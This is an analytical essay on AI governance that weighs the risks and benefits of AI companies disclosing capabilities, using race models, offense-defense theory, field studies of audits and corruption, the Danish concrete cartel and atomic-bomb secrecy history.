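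If the capabilities are instead 1.8 and 0.4, the chance of disaster is 10% under private knowledge and zero under public knowledge. With public knowledge, the leader knows that the second team could not catch up even by abandoning every precaution, so the leader can be as careful as it likes.

So publishing capabilities makes some races safer and others far more dangerous. The formulas give these averages over all possible pairs of teams:

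| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, publicity raises the risk because close races are common. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner takes a risk of 80% or more only if both teams are very weak, which happens 4% of the time. When capabilities are public, the winner takes that much risk whenever the teams are within 0.2 of each other, which happens 19% of the time. In the second row, the teams dislike each other less and capability matters less, and publishing capabilities is safer than letting each team know only its own. Armstrong and colleagues therefore don't show that secrecy is always safer, although people sometimes cite the paper that way. In both rows, the risk is lowest when teams don't know even their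 own capabilities, which no disclosure policy can bring about.

### What the result depends on

The team with the higher score always wins in this game, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that certainty with a probability. If one side leads by k, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−mk)),

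where m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time.

Developers have less reason to cut corners when luck plays a larger part in who wins, particularly if they are close rivals who can see each other's capabilities. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' worked example, the parameter m is lower when luck matters more. With enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. They expect m to be low while researchers are still searching for a working approach, and high when each new version refines the last. Much recent AI progress has come from scaling up known methods, which suggests that m is fairly high, but nobody has measured it.

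Their historical examples mainly show how the two effects look in practice. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four, so accurate public figures might have prevented some of the rush. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, accurately showed the United States that it had a close rival, and it sped up its own satellite programme in response. The authors chose these cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases can't test it.

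The original game also counts only the winner's precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that everybody takes less care when the loser can cause a disaster too, because each side bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that the risk shared by highly adversarial rivals can fall if the laggard catches up. A leader might also share some technical knowledge in return for the laggard's promise not to pursue a dangerous technology, as in *The IAEA Solution*.

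None of these games includes voters, courts or customers who might act on what they learn. The games also don't model a team seizing power over anyone, except by treating winning as valuable. A result about accidents in a contest between two rivals therefore can't settle whether the public should know what both are doing.

Some experimental evidence suggests that position in a race affects behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race game. Their measured risk preferences did not significantly predict unsafe choices once the researchers accounted for each player's position and the history of play. The players were not running companies, but their choices moved in the direction the theory predicts.

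### If everyone is already racing

Kokotajlo thinks rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. Taken literally, this means every team has already set its safety level, s, to zero. News about a rival then can't lower s any further, so the result of *Racing to the Precipice* no longer applies.

But companies working "about as hard as they could" may still be able to go faster, for instance by dropping safety tests. Anthropic's promised 14-day wait suggests that at least one leading company still takes precautions it could abandon. Companies can also redirect their efforts. Ding (2026) points out in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that OpenAI reported starting a targeted attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Kokotajlo's claim weakens the argument against disclosure, probably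 by a lot, but doesn't remove it.

The companies' reasons for racing also matter. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a certain market size, firms will race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. If they meant it, each company's problem is that it can't count on the others to stop.

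In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that push a technology forward. The further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ruins both. A firm can stop for good, but its rival finds out only after a delay. Until then, the firm that stopped falls behind and still faces the risk its rival creates. If the delay is short, stopping can be worthwhile because the rival will soon find out and stop as well. If the delay is too long, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

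Even perfect information does not make two rivals as cautious as a monopolist. With one set of the paper's illustrative parameters, a monopolist would stop after about 1.9 units of progress, while two rivals who saw each other perfectly might continue to about 3.5. Fudenberg and Koh also find that more transparency can prevent an early stop before still more transparency restores it. If the firms only half trust each other, each may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and better monitoring reduces what it loses by waiting.

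In this model, the rival needs to see whether a company has stopped, not how capable its AI systems are. A developer could show this by letting inspectors confirm that its training computers were idle, without publishing any test results. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds internal systems that a company's rivals haven't seen. But it assumes that these systems create profit and risk only once they are deployed, after a delay, so it leaves out the danger that a company's own staff will misuse one or lose control of it before then.

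### Warnings that rivals overhear

A company that warns the public about a dangerous capability also reveals that it has probably made progress. In Ding's model, a laboratory finds proof of a hazard and decides whether to publish a warning. Defenders then take precautions, but a rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up. Publishing lowers the chance of an accident if

benefit of precautions > added risk from a faster rival × chance that the rival speeds up.

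In Ding's illustration, the precautions lower the chance of an accident by three percentage points, and a rival speeding up raises it by four. The warning therefore helps on balance if the rival is less than 75% likely to speed up.

Suppose the government rewards companies for warnings. In the same example, a moderate reward produces a 61% chance that the rival speeds up, which is low enough that warnings still reduce accidents. A larger reward brings more warnings but makes the rival certain to speed up, so the warnings do more harm than good. The most advanced laboratories also stay silent more often, because they have the most to lose if rivals pursue them.

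A confidential channel to defenders works much better, even if it reaches fewer of them. When Ding adds one alongside public warnings, the rival's chance of responding to a public warning falls from 61% to 8%, and the overall reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large. The parameters are invented, so only the direction of these effects means much. The model also counts only accidents, so it leaves out that a confidential report gives voters no chance to object to what the company is doing, which may be why they wanted the information.

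According to Ding, a laboratory that shares in the losses from an accident and gains nothing else by speaking will issue a voluntary warning only when doing so makes an accident less likely. This no longer holds if the warning is good publicity, because a company that profits from sounding dangerous might issue warnings that make everyone less safe. Sam Altman alleged such a motive when he called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing".

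### Flaws that nobody can patch

Ding assumes that defenders know what to do with a warning. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when that is true. Publishing research helps attackers only if they would not otherwise have had the knowledge and can use it. It helps defenders only if they learn something new, a good defence exists, and it can reach the people who need it.

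Attackers of middling ability gain most from disclosure, because they are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Who falls into this group depends on what a developer releases. A scientific insight is most useful to capable groups that had almost reached it themselves, while model weights are most useful to people who couldn't afford to train the model.

Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this defence because everyone in a field could use it at once. They suggest researchers instead ask what rule they want the whole field to follow.

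Software flaws suit disclosure unusually well, and many computer-security researchers have come to favour it, with results that a later section examines. A programmer can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Other weaknesses are harder to fix:

- In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system.
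- Some viruses resist vaccines, so knowing how to make one may not help anyone protect against it.
- The design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better shelter.
- Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up.

AI often imitates people, so Shevlane and Dafoe thought its misuse would tend to exploit habits of this last kind. Detectors offer limited help, because an attacker can train an AI to evade them, and screening every phone call would be costly and intrusive. They tentatively concluded that publication in AI would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

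AI models have since become good at finding software flaws, so some of the danger again comes from weaknesses that people can fix, if they install the fixes quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe also left out the other benefits of publication, such as holding laboratories to account.

### More money on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered flaws. In each, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

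An invented example shows how this can happen with software. A program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender are equally likely to find each one. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker must find one that the defender missed. If each side has a 10% chance of finding each flaw, the attacker has a 61% chance of getting in. If better tools raise both sides to 50%, the attacker's chance rises to 94%. At 99%, it falls to about 9%, because the defender has found nearly every flaw.

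Publishing a tool that finds flaws might therefore be harmful this year and helpful later, even if the same people have it both times. The example overstates the defender's advantage, though, because programmers keep adding new flaws and many users install repairs late or never. Giving defenders the tool first, as Anthropic did in April, can move them towards 99% while attackers are still at 10%, but only if defenders use the head start.

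### Experts who play safe

The information discussed so far has been about technology, but much of what reformers want companies to disclose is about people, such as who approved a release and what the safety staff advised. The economist Andrea Prat showed in "The Wrong Kind of Transparency" (2005) that revealing what experts did, as opposed to what resulted, can make their decisions worse. When their actions are visible, experts who want to look able may ignore useful private evidence and do what people expect an able expert to do.

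In an invented example, an evaluator must approve or block each new model, and 70% of models are safe. Able evaluators always judge correctly, while weak ones do no better than a coin toss. Half of evaluators are able, and none knows which type they are.

Able evaluators approve 70% of models and weak ones approve 50%. If the public sees only the decision, an evaluator who approves a model therefore seems more likely to be able (58%) than one who blocks it (38%). This gives an evaluator who finds signs of danger a reason to keep quiet and approve the model. If every evaluator does so, they approve all the models, including the 30% that are dangerous, and nobody learns which evaluators are able.

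If the public instead sees only whether each decision turned out to be right, evaluators look most competent when they decide correctly, so they follow their evidence. Dangerous models then get through in 7.5% of cases.

In this example, the problem disappears if the public sees both the decision and the truth about the model. That is hard to arrange when an evaluator blocks a release, because people may never learn whether the model would have done harm. One compromise would be to publish incidents promptly and individual advice later, when there is more evidence to judge it by.

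In Prat's model, experts want to seem clever but don't take bribes or plot to seize power, so his argument doesn't apply to people who do. If an executive secretly orders staff to train a loyalty into an AI model, the public needs to know about the order itself, before its consequences appear. Prat's model, like Madison's case for closed debates, therefore supports some privacy for honest advice but not for orders.

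### Prices that everyone can see

Disclosure can also help companies collude to keep prices high. Each firm in a cartel is tempted to secretly undercut the others to win customers. George Stigler argued in "A Theory of Oligopoly" (1964) that the difficulty of detecting this cheating limits what a cartel can do. Published prices make the cheating easy to detect.

With invented numbers, suppose a firm earns 10 a month in a cartel, 18 while it cheats undetected, and 4 once the others have noticed and cut their prices for good. The firm values each month's profit at 80% of the month before. Staying in the cartel is worth

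10/(1 − 0.8) = 50.

If the other firms notice the cheating after one month, cheating is worth 18 + (0.8 × 4)/(1 − 0.8) = 34, so the firm stays loyal. If they take three months to notice, cheating is worth about 54, and the cartel collapses. A law that made prices public every month could therefore sustain a cartel that would have collapsed if prices had stayed secret, which is one explanation for what happened when Denmark published concrete prices.

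Published prices also help customers find a bargain, and where there are many sellers, that benefit may well outweigh the risk of collusion. The risk is greatest when a few firms sell similar things and newcomers can't easily enter, which describes the market for the most advanced AI fairly well. These firms could coordinate on more than prices. Detailed and frequent reports on computing power or safety spending would let them enforce an understanding that nobody spends much on safety.

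The same visibility could support an agreement to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, quick news about a rival makes it worthwhile for a company to stop, just as it makes it worthwhile for cartel members to keep prices high. Outsiders would welcome a slowdown but suffer from a cartel. If companies sent detailed figures to an auditor and published only totals after a delay, cartel members would find it harder to police one another. A pause would also be harder to maintain, unless the auditor could tell everyone immediately when a company broke it.

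### Weighing one disclosure

These models can be combined into a rough test. A disclosure is better than silence if

dD + pP > aA + cC.

With probability d, defenders learn something useful and prevent harm D. With probability p, somebody uses the information to stop an abuse of power that would have done harm P. With probability a, attackers gain something they lacked and do harm A. With probability c, competitors respond by cutting corners, which adds expected harm C.

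Suppose a company has a model that finds software flaws. The values D = 20, P = 50, A = 40 and C = 15 are invented.

| | Announce the model and its test results | Publish working attacks as well | Announce, and give the attacks only to those who can repair the flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders (dD) | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 0.6 × 20 = 12 | 0.8 × 20 = 16 |
| Restraint of power (pP) | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 |
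| Attackers (aA) | 0.05 × 40 = 2 | 0.6 × 40 = 24 | 0.1 × 40 = 4 |
| Competitors (cC) | 0.4 × 15 = 6 | 0.4 × 15 = 6 | 0.4 × 15 = 6 |
| Net benefit | +7 | −13 | +11 |

The announcement passes the test, which means it is better than silence, but the third option is better still. Most disagreements in this debate are about the values of the lowercase variables. If Kokotajlo is right that rivals can't race any harder, c is close to zero and the announcement is worth 13. If rivals are certain to cut corners and nobody can restrain the company, the announcement is worth −7. P is the least certain value, because there is no agreed way to compare a seizure of power with a wave of cyberattacks.

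The company would also leave out the 5 units from restraining power, because they benefit the public at its expense, so it would value the announcement at only 2. If informing its rivals cost it more than 2 in lost business, it would not announce the model, even though the public would gain 7 from the announcement.

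## Field studies of transparency, corruption and collusion

Disclosure restrains powerful people only if someone uses the information against them. Nobody has measured how often that would happen to AI companies, but economists and political scientists have measured it for mayors, village heads and members of parliament. In the best of these studies, a lottery decided whose conduct became public, so the researchers could be fairly sure that publicity caused the differences they found.

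### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending auditors to see how they had spent federal money. Ten to 15 auditors spent about ten days in each place, going through the accounts and checking that roads and clinics existed. Their report went to prosecutors and the local legislature, and a summary went to the press and onto the internet. In São Francisco do Conde, the auditors found that the municipality had paid R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million. It later emerged that the contractor had given the mayor's family an apartment.

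Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could stand again in October 2004. The government released its findings on 205 of them before the election and on the other 168 afterwards, so only voters in the first group could take them into account. On average, mayors in the first group were 3.6 percentage points less likely to win re-election, a small difference that could easily be chance.

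The effect was larger in some towns than the average suggests, depending on what the auditors found. About 40% of mayors normally won a second term. Publishing a report before the vote cut the mayor's chances by seven percentage points if it listed two corrupt acts, and by almost 14 if it listed three. Voters seem to have expected some corruption and punished only mayors who exceeded it. In places with a local radio station, a report of two corrupt acts lowered the mayor's chances by 11 points, while a clean report raised them by 17. Radio stations weren't randomly assigned, so towns that had them may have differed in other ways, although the result held after controlling for education, urbanisation and political competition. Rivals also publicised the findings. In the small city of Vicosa, the challenger showed the audit report on a large screen downtown, and the mayor lost by 200 votes.

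Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, tested whether the audits also reduced corruption in later administrations. By 2015 the lottery had picked 1,949 municipalities, some more than once, so the researchers could compare municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Corruption was 8% lower in those audited before. In municipalities with local media, it also fell by 7.5% with each additional audit of a neighbouring municipality, presumably because mayors heard the news and thought they might be next.

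An earlier audit made legal action against officials 20% more likely. Avis and colleagues modeled how mayors weigh their risks and estimated that fear of legal consequences accounted for 72% of the fall in corruption, and elections for much less. The 72% depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the estimate of an 8% fall comes from the audit lottery. If the 72% is roughly right, the reports restrained mayors mainly because prosecutors read them.

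Audits may have less effect when officials can predict them. In Puerto Rico, where audits were not random, reports released just before an election reduced corruption, but the improvement had disappeared by later rounds of audits.

### School grants in Uganda

In the mid-1990s, Ugandan primary schools received only about a fifth of the grants the central government intended for them. Local officials took the rest or spent it on political patronage. From late 1997, national newspapers printed the amount and date of each transfer to the districts, so that parents and head teachers could ask where the money had gone. *The Power of Information* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2004) reports that the share of grant money not reaching schools fell from 80% in 1995 to less than 20% in 2001.

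People often attribute this improvement to the newspaper campaign, but a lot else changed in those six years. For example, Uganda abolished most primary school fees in 1997, which gave parents and politicians more reason to care about the grants. The economist Paul Hubbard argued in 2007 that the campaign was part of a wider set of reforms and could not account for the whole improvement. Reinikka and Svensson used the distance from each school to the nearest newspaper seller to isolate the campaign's effect. Ferraz and Finan, citing a 2005 paper by the same pair, put that effect at a 13% increase in the share of its entitlement that a school received, which is worthwhile but far smaller than the headline figures suggest.

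In *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling*, Reinikka and Svensson also credited the campaign with raising enrolment and improving learning. A replication, *Information Reduces Corruption and Improves Enrolment (But Not Schooling)*, confirmed that the campaign reduced the theft. It confirmed the rise in enrolment only with a better measure, which the original researchers introduced later, and could not confirm that children learned more.

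### Freedom of information laws

Freedom of information laws give citizens a right to request the documents they want, whereas the Ugandan government chose what to publish. The effects of these laws are harder to measure because countries don't adopt them at random. Samia Costa compared countries before and after adoption in a 2013 article and found no fall in perceived corruption, which if anything rose in the first few years. This could mean that the laws fail, or that they work by exposing scandals.

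Adriana Cordis and Patrick Warren tried to separate these possibilities in "Sunshine as Disinfectant" (2014), using convictions of state and local officials in the United States. After a state replaced a weak law with a strong one, the conviction rate roughly doubled, then gradually declined. They interpret the jump as better detection and the decline as officials committing about 20% fewer corrupt acts. This is plausible, but the 20% is an inference because nobody can count undetected crimes.

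A small experiment in Delhi shows how a freedom-of-information law can help an individual. Leonid Peisakhin and Paul Pinto (2010) followed slum residents applying for ration cards. Some of them filed a formal request asking about the status of their application, and this worked almost as well as paying a bribe. India's law lets the authorities fine an official who ignores a request, so the official handling the application had a personal reason to deal with it.

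### Roads in Java

Most of this research relies on convictions, perceptions or what auditors chose to write down. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) measured theft more directly, in 608 Indonesian villages each about to surface a road with a government grant, typically about $8,800. When the roads were finished, engineers dug holes in them to measure the sand, rock and gravel, and other staff checked local prices and wages. The missing money was the gap between the cost estimated from this information and the cost in the village accounts. Even honest builders lose some sand, so Olken built four short test roads to find out how much. On average, about 24% of the money was missing.

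In some villages, chosen at random, officials learned before construction began that government auditors were certain to visit. Elsewhere the chance of an audit was about 4%. Roughly 28% of spending went missing in villages that were not promised an audit, and the promise cut that share by about eight percentage points. Auditors read out their findings at an open village meeting, so the audits worked partly through publicity. They seem to have worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. In those villages, the share of spending that went missing fell to about 6%.

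Olken also tried to get villagers to monitor the project. Officials already had to account for the money at public meetings, but people in Java consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head decided whom to invite. Olken's team sent hundreds of invitations per village and, in some places, included an anonymous comment form. Attendance rose by about 40%, and villagers talked slightly more about corruption, but the amount of missing money barely changed.

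The invitations reduced theft from wages, because labourers knew what they had earned and wanted to be paid. They had no effect on theft of materials, which made up about three-quarters of the spending. Each villager would have gained only a little from a thicker layer of gravel, so no one had much reason to complain. The comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, because village leaders otherwise steered them to their own supporters.

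Even when villages were certain to be audited, almost a fifth of the money went missing. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but these were mostly poor paperwork, which does not prove theft. Officials also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which the auditors didn't check.

### Telling voters directly

Radio reports may lead voters to punish bad politicians, and researchers in a project called Metaketa tested whether leaflets and similar messages do the same. They agreed on a common design, ran separate experiments and promised in advance to publish the results whatever they were. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) combined six trials from Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, with 24,007 observations in all. Within two months of an election, voters received a leaflet, text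 message or video about the incumbent's record and how it compared with those of other politicians.

The messages made almost no difference. Support for the incumbent rose by 0.6 percentage points when the news was better than a voter expected and by 0.4 points when it was worse, but neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero. The trials were large enough to reliably detect a change of about five points, so they could have missed a small effect. But the 95% confidence interval for bad news extends down only to −2.8 points, a much smaller drop than the seven points Ferraz and Finan found for mayors with two corrupt acts.

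The gap has several possible explanations. Some of the trials gave voters fairly mild information, such as how often a legislator took part in debates, whereas the Brazilian audits described fraud. The trials' messages also reached people privately. When voters hear about a fraud on the radio, they know their neighbours have heard it too, and the mayor's opponents can campaign on it. Studies with striking results are also easier to publish, so the earlier literature may have made informing voters look more effective than it usually is.

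### When the wrong people are watching

Delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly question government ministers in sessions whose transcripts were already public in 2010. But each file ran to 200 pages or more, and a team of researchers needed over a month to work out from them what each delegate had done. To make this easier, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, worked with the country's leading online newspaper. The newspaper gave 144 randomly chosen delegates their own web pages, with everything they said in the session and a scorecard comparing them with their colleagues.

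On average the delegates' behaviour did not change. But in provinces with the most internet subscriptions, about eight for every 100 people, exposed delegates asked one question fewer than the others. The share of their questions that criticised the government fell more than 12 percentage points below that of other delegates. They gave more speeches on draft laws, which are unlikely to embarrass a minister. Exposed delegates were 10% less likely to be in the next assembly, mainly because those in charge did not renominate them or moved them to districts that were harder to win. Malesky and colleagues found no sign that voters had reacted.

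In *Sunshine works*, a reply from the World Bank, Anderson (2013) disputes this reading. Anderson calculates that the same results predict a slightly positive, but not statistically significant, effect in the conditions where more than 80% of delegates work. The two groups of delegates also differed somewhat before the experiment began. Malesky and colleagues call the internet findings more speculative because good connections were not randomly assigned to provinces. The experiment therefore gives only moderate evidence that exposure silences critics, and better evidence that publicity does little to improve politicians when voters cannot remove them.

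People who use information against the powerful may risk their lives. Dunning and colleagues mention that dozens of Indian activists have been murdered after making requests under the same law that helped the Delhi slum residents.

### Denmark publishes the price of concrete

In the early 1990s, Danish concrete makers posted high list prices but gave individual customers secret discounts, typically of more than 25%. The Competition Council, which enforced competition law, thought customers would bargain harder if they knew what others paid. In October 1993 it decided to collect actual prices from 18 plants in three regions and publish each plant's prices about every three months.

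*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that the average price of the two grades of concrete in the survey rose by 15–20% within a year, while general inflation was 1–2%. The timing suggests a link to the published figures. The first figures came out in April 1994 and the second set in early July. Between April and July, prices at four plants in and around Aarhus rose by 20–25%. The plants' prices had differed from their average by up to 30%, but ended up within about 2–4% of it, and the largest discounts disappeared.

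The economists looked for explanations other than collusion. Construction was recovering from a recession, but concrete output in 1994 was still below its 1991 level. A capacity shortage is unlikely, because in 1987 the industry produced over 50% more than in 1994 while using only about 41% of its capacity. Wages and energy prices hardly moved, and cement got cheaper. The most likely explanation, which follows Stigler's theory of cartels, is that firms stopped undercutting each other once their rivals could see them do it.

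The regional pattern fits this too. Prices rose much less around Copenhagen, where the Council sampled only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where most plants had no close competitor to watch. But Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before January 1994 and none from regions the Council left out, so they cannot rule out another cause. The Council stopped publishing in 1996 and conceded that list prices and actual prices had moved closer together only because actual prices had risen.

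Publishing prices had the opposite result in Buenos Aires. According to research that Avis and colleagues cite, public hospitals paid 15% less for standard supplies after the government began to circulate the prices that each was paying. This happened during a crackdown on corruption, so publication may not explain the whole saving. Publication also put pressure on different people in the two places. In Buenos Aires, the government could discipline hospital buyers who were shown to be paying too much, whereas publication in Denmark exposed sellers who were charging too little, and their competitors were best placed to punish them.

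Information helps colluding firms police each other only if it names each firm, covers real transactions, and is recent and credible. The Danish government was especially helpful in making the figures credible. A trade association could have collected the same figures, but a firm that gives secret discounts has a reason to lie to it.

Someone trying to catch colluders needs different information. Records of meetings and messages between rivals can prove an agreement, and cost figures can show whether a price rise was justified. Past prices are also useful, and Albaek and colleagues built their case from the Council's own publications. But an investigator can use prices that are a year old or confidential, and neither kind would have helped a concrete maker police its rivals.

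AI companies publish list prices for access to their models but negotiate discounts with large customers in private. A regulator that published those discounts would risk repeating the Danish mistake. It would be much safer to publish a log of the companies' meetings with each other and any agreements they made about which models to release or hold back, because the companies already know what they said and only outsiders would learn anything.

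### From mayors to AI companies

Publicity worked best when people could easily tell that something was wrong. A Ugandan parent had to compare one number in the newspaper with what the school had received, and a Javanese labourer only had to remember a day's wage. Customers can similarly notice when an AI company raises its prices or a chatbot gives dangerous advice. But a hidden loyalty, or a safety team that never got the computing power it was promised, is harder to detect. As with the missing gravel, finding it takes an expert with permission to investigate, and most people have little reason to spend their own time looking.

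This favours having auditors publish their conclusions over publishing raw information. Brazil needed a lottery because it had about 5,500 municipalities, but so few companies build the most advanced models that auditors could visit them all. Olken's results suggest that companies would change some of their behaviour once they knew a visit was coming. The auditors would need to be independent, as they were in Brazil, where mayors could not choose what was examined. The AI companies in METR's 2026 report could strike out whatever they liked. Companies might also shift misconduct to areas the auditors did not check, as Indonesian officials did when they hired their relatives. If auditors examined only models on public sale, for instance, a company could do its riskiest work with internal ones.

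Someone must also be able to punish what the auditors find, and AI companies are less comparable to mayors in this respect. Nobody elects the head of an AI company, and the people the company endangers may be neither its customers nor its employees. Brazil's mayors seem to have feared prosecutors more than voters, and the nearest equivalent to those prosecutors for AI companies is courts and regulators. The penalties in an AI disclosure law may therefore matter as much as what it requires companies to publish.

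The Vietnamese experiment suggests caution about which people transparency should expose. A safety researcher at an AI company is in some ways like one of the delegates, because the public might admire her for asking awkward questions but her managers decide whether she keeps her job. If companies had to publish what each employee said about a new model, and employees had no protection against retaliation, they might well say less.

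The studies also cover much smaller wrongdoing than a seizure of power. Courts and voters can still punish a mayor who steals from a road budget, and other mayors can learn from what happens. After a successful seizure of power, there might be no chance to punish those responsible or apply the lessons.

Where publicity reduced corruption in Brazil, Uganda and Indonesia, a national government was exposing officials below it. It wanted the theft to stop and could send auditors, withhold money or prosecute. An AI company whose government wants to restrain it is in a similar position to those officials, so the evidence gives some reason to expect disclosure to help. None of these experiments tested publicity against the people at the top. If a company's leaders were colluding with the president, as Kokotajlo fears, the closest parallel would be Vietnam, where the people with the power to punish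 used that power against the delegates.

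## Cases of dangerous knowledge published or withheld

The researchers in Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam could compare officials whose conduct became public with officials whose conduct did not. Nobody can do that with the design of a bomb. The evidence on dangerous knowledge comes from single cases, in which people made one choice and never saw where the other would have led. In each of these four cases, people argued about what to release and to whom:

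| Case | What people withheld, and from whom | Who learned it anyway | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1940–1949 | The project and the design, from the public, most of Congress and most other countries | Soviet intelligence | A Soviet bomb, probably two or three years early |
| Bird flu studies, 2011–2012 | Methods, from everyone but reviewers and some colleagues | An unknown number of scientists | Full publication and no known attack |
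| Software flaws, since the 1980s | Each flaw, from users and attackers, until a repair exists | Some attackers, often for months | Faster repairs, and attacks on people who install them late |
| Cryptography, 2026 | Methods and the names of algorithms, from nearly everyone | Nobody has said | Faster replacement of old encryption, and much guessing |

### The atomic bomb

In Bostrom's alternative history, the physicist Leo Szilard can't get his colleagues to stop publishing. In 1940 the real Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Germany never got a reactor working. Fermi's unpublished measurement may have contributed to that, but historians disagree about how much it slowed the Germans, since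 their army also had costs to consider.

Withholding research can also reveal the secret it is meant to protect. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

The Manhattan Project came to employ more than 100,000 people and cost about $2 billion, but in Congress only a few leaders knew what it was for. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. The secretary of war asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Truman got a full account only in April 1945, after he became president.

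Secrecy also kept the scientists' objections inside the project. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators knew that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. This removed many scientists' reason for joining, but few of them heard about it. The following July, Szilard and dozens of colleagues petitioned the president not to use the bomb on Japan without first publishing surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. The petition never reached him. Openness might not have changed the decision, since 85% of Americans approved of the bombing in a Gallup poll that August, although they were asked after it had happened, as the war was ending.

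Meanwhile Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, were passing the design to the Soviet Union, which closely copied it for its first test in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies. By that estimate, the spying saved only about two or three years. One reason it didn't save more is that the Soviet Union was short of uranium.

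Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a long account of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. It covered the physics, the organisation and the general methods, but left out the bomb's design and most of the engineering. Smyth wrote that citizens could not decide policy wisely unless they were informed, and he expected engineers and scientists to explain the subject to everybody else. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted the account published to set a clear boundary, so that people who had worked on the bomb could discuss what was in it and nothing more.

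Smyth's hope was partly fulfilled. Scientists campaigned against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large say over atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress gave control to a civilian commission instead. The same law automatically made information about bomb design secret, no matter who produced it. Smyth's account also showed other governments which methods had worked. This added little risk in the Soviet case, because the spies had supplied much more, but it presumably added more in the case of countries without spies at Los Alamos.

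In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the atomic bomb project before the bomb was ready, because he expected an arms race otherwise. They refused, and agreed that Bohr should be watched. In June 1950 he appealed publicly to the United Nations for an "open world", in which countries would give each other full access to information about their science and weapons. He thought governments would then stop fearing what others might be hiding. The Korean War began about two weeks later, and no country took up the proposal. The episode therefore shows that governments in the middle of a rivalry did not want to go first, but not whether an open world would have worked.

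By the 1960s, American officials wondered how much protection secrecy still gave. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment. It hired physicists with new doctorates and no knowledge of weapons to design a nuclear bomb from published sources. When they wanted to test an idea, they described the test, and the laboratory's experts told them what would have happened. By 1967 the physicists had a design that the experts thought credible.

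The experiment showed that a competent government could probably design a bomb without stealing anything, but not that anyone could make one. The physicists didn't need to obtain plutonium, and they had 20 years of published physics to draw on and some of the best weapons designers in the world to answer their questions. Secrets about producing bomb material have been more useful. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

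In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that the Manhattan Project had taught people the wrong lesson. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. Outside experts can't correct the mistakes of a secret project.
2. Insiders who notice a mistake can't call on outsiders to back them up, so the most powerful person wins the argument.
3. Secrecy also hides waste and favouritism, and those who benefit want it to continue.
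4. These habits take years to develop, so an open society that turns to secrecy in an emergency enjoys the advantages before it pays the costs.

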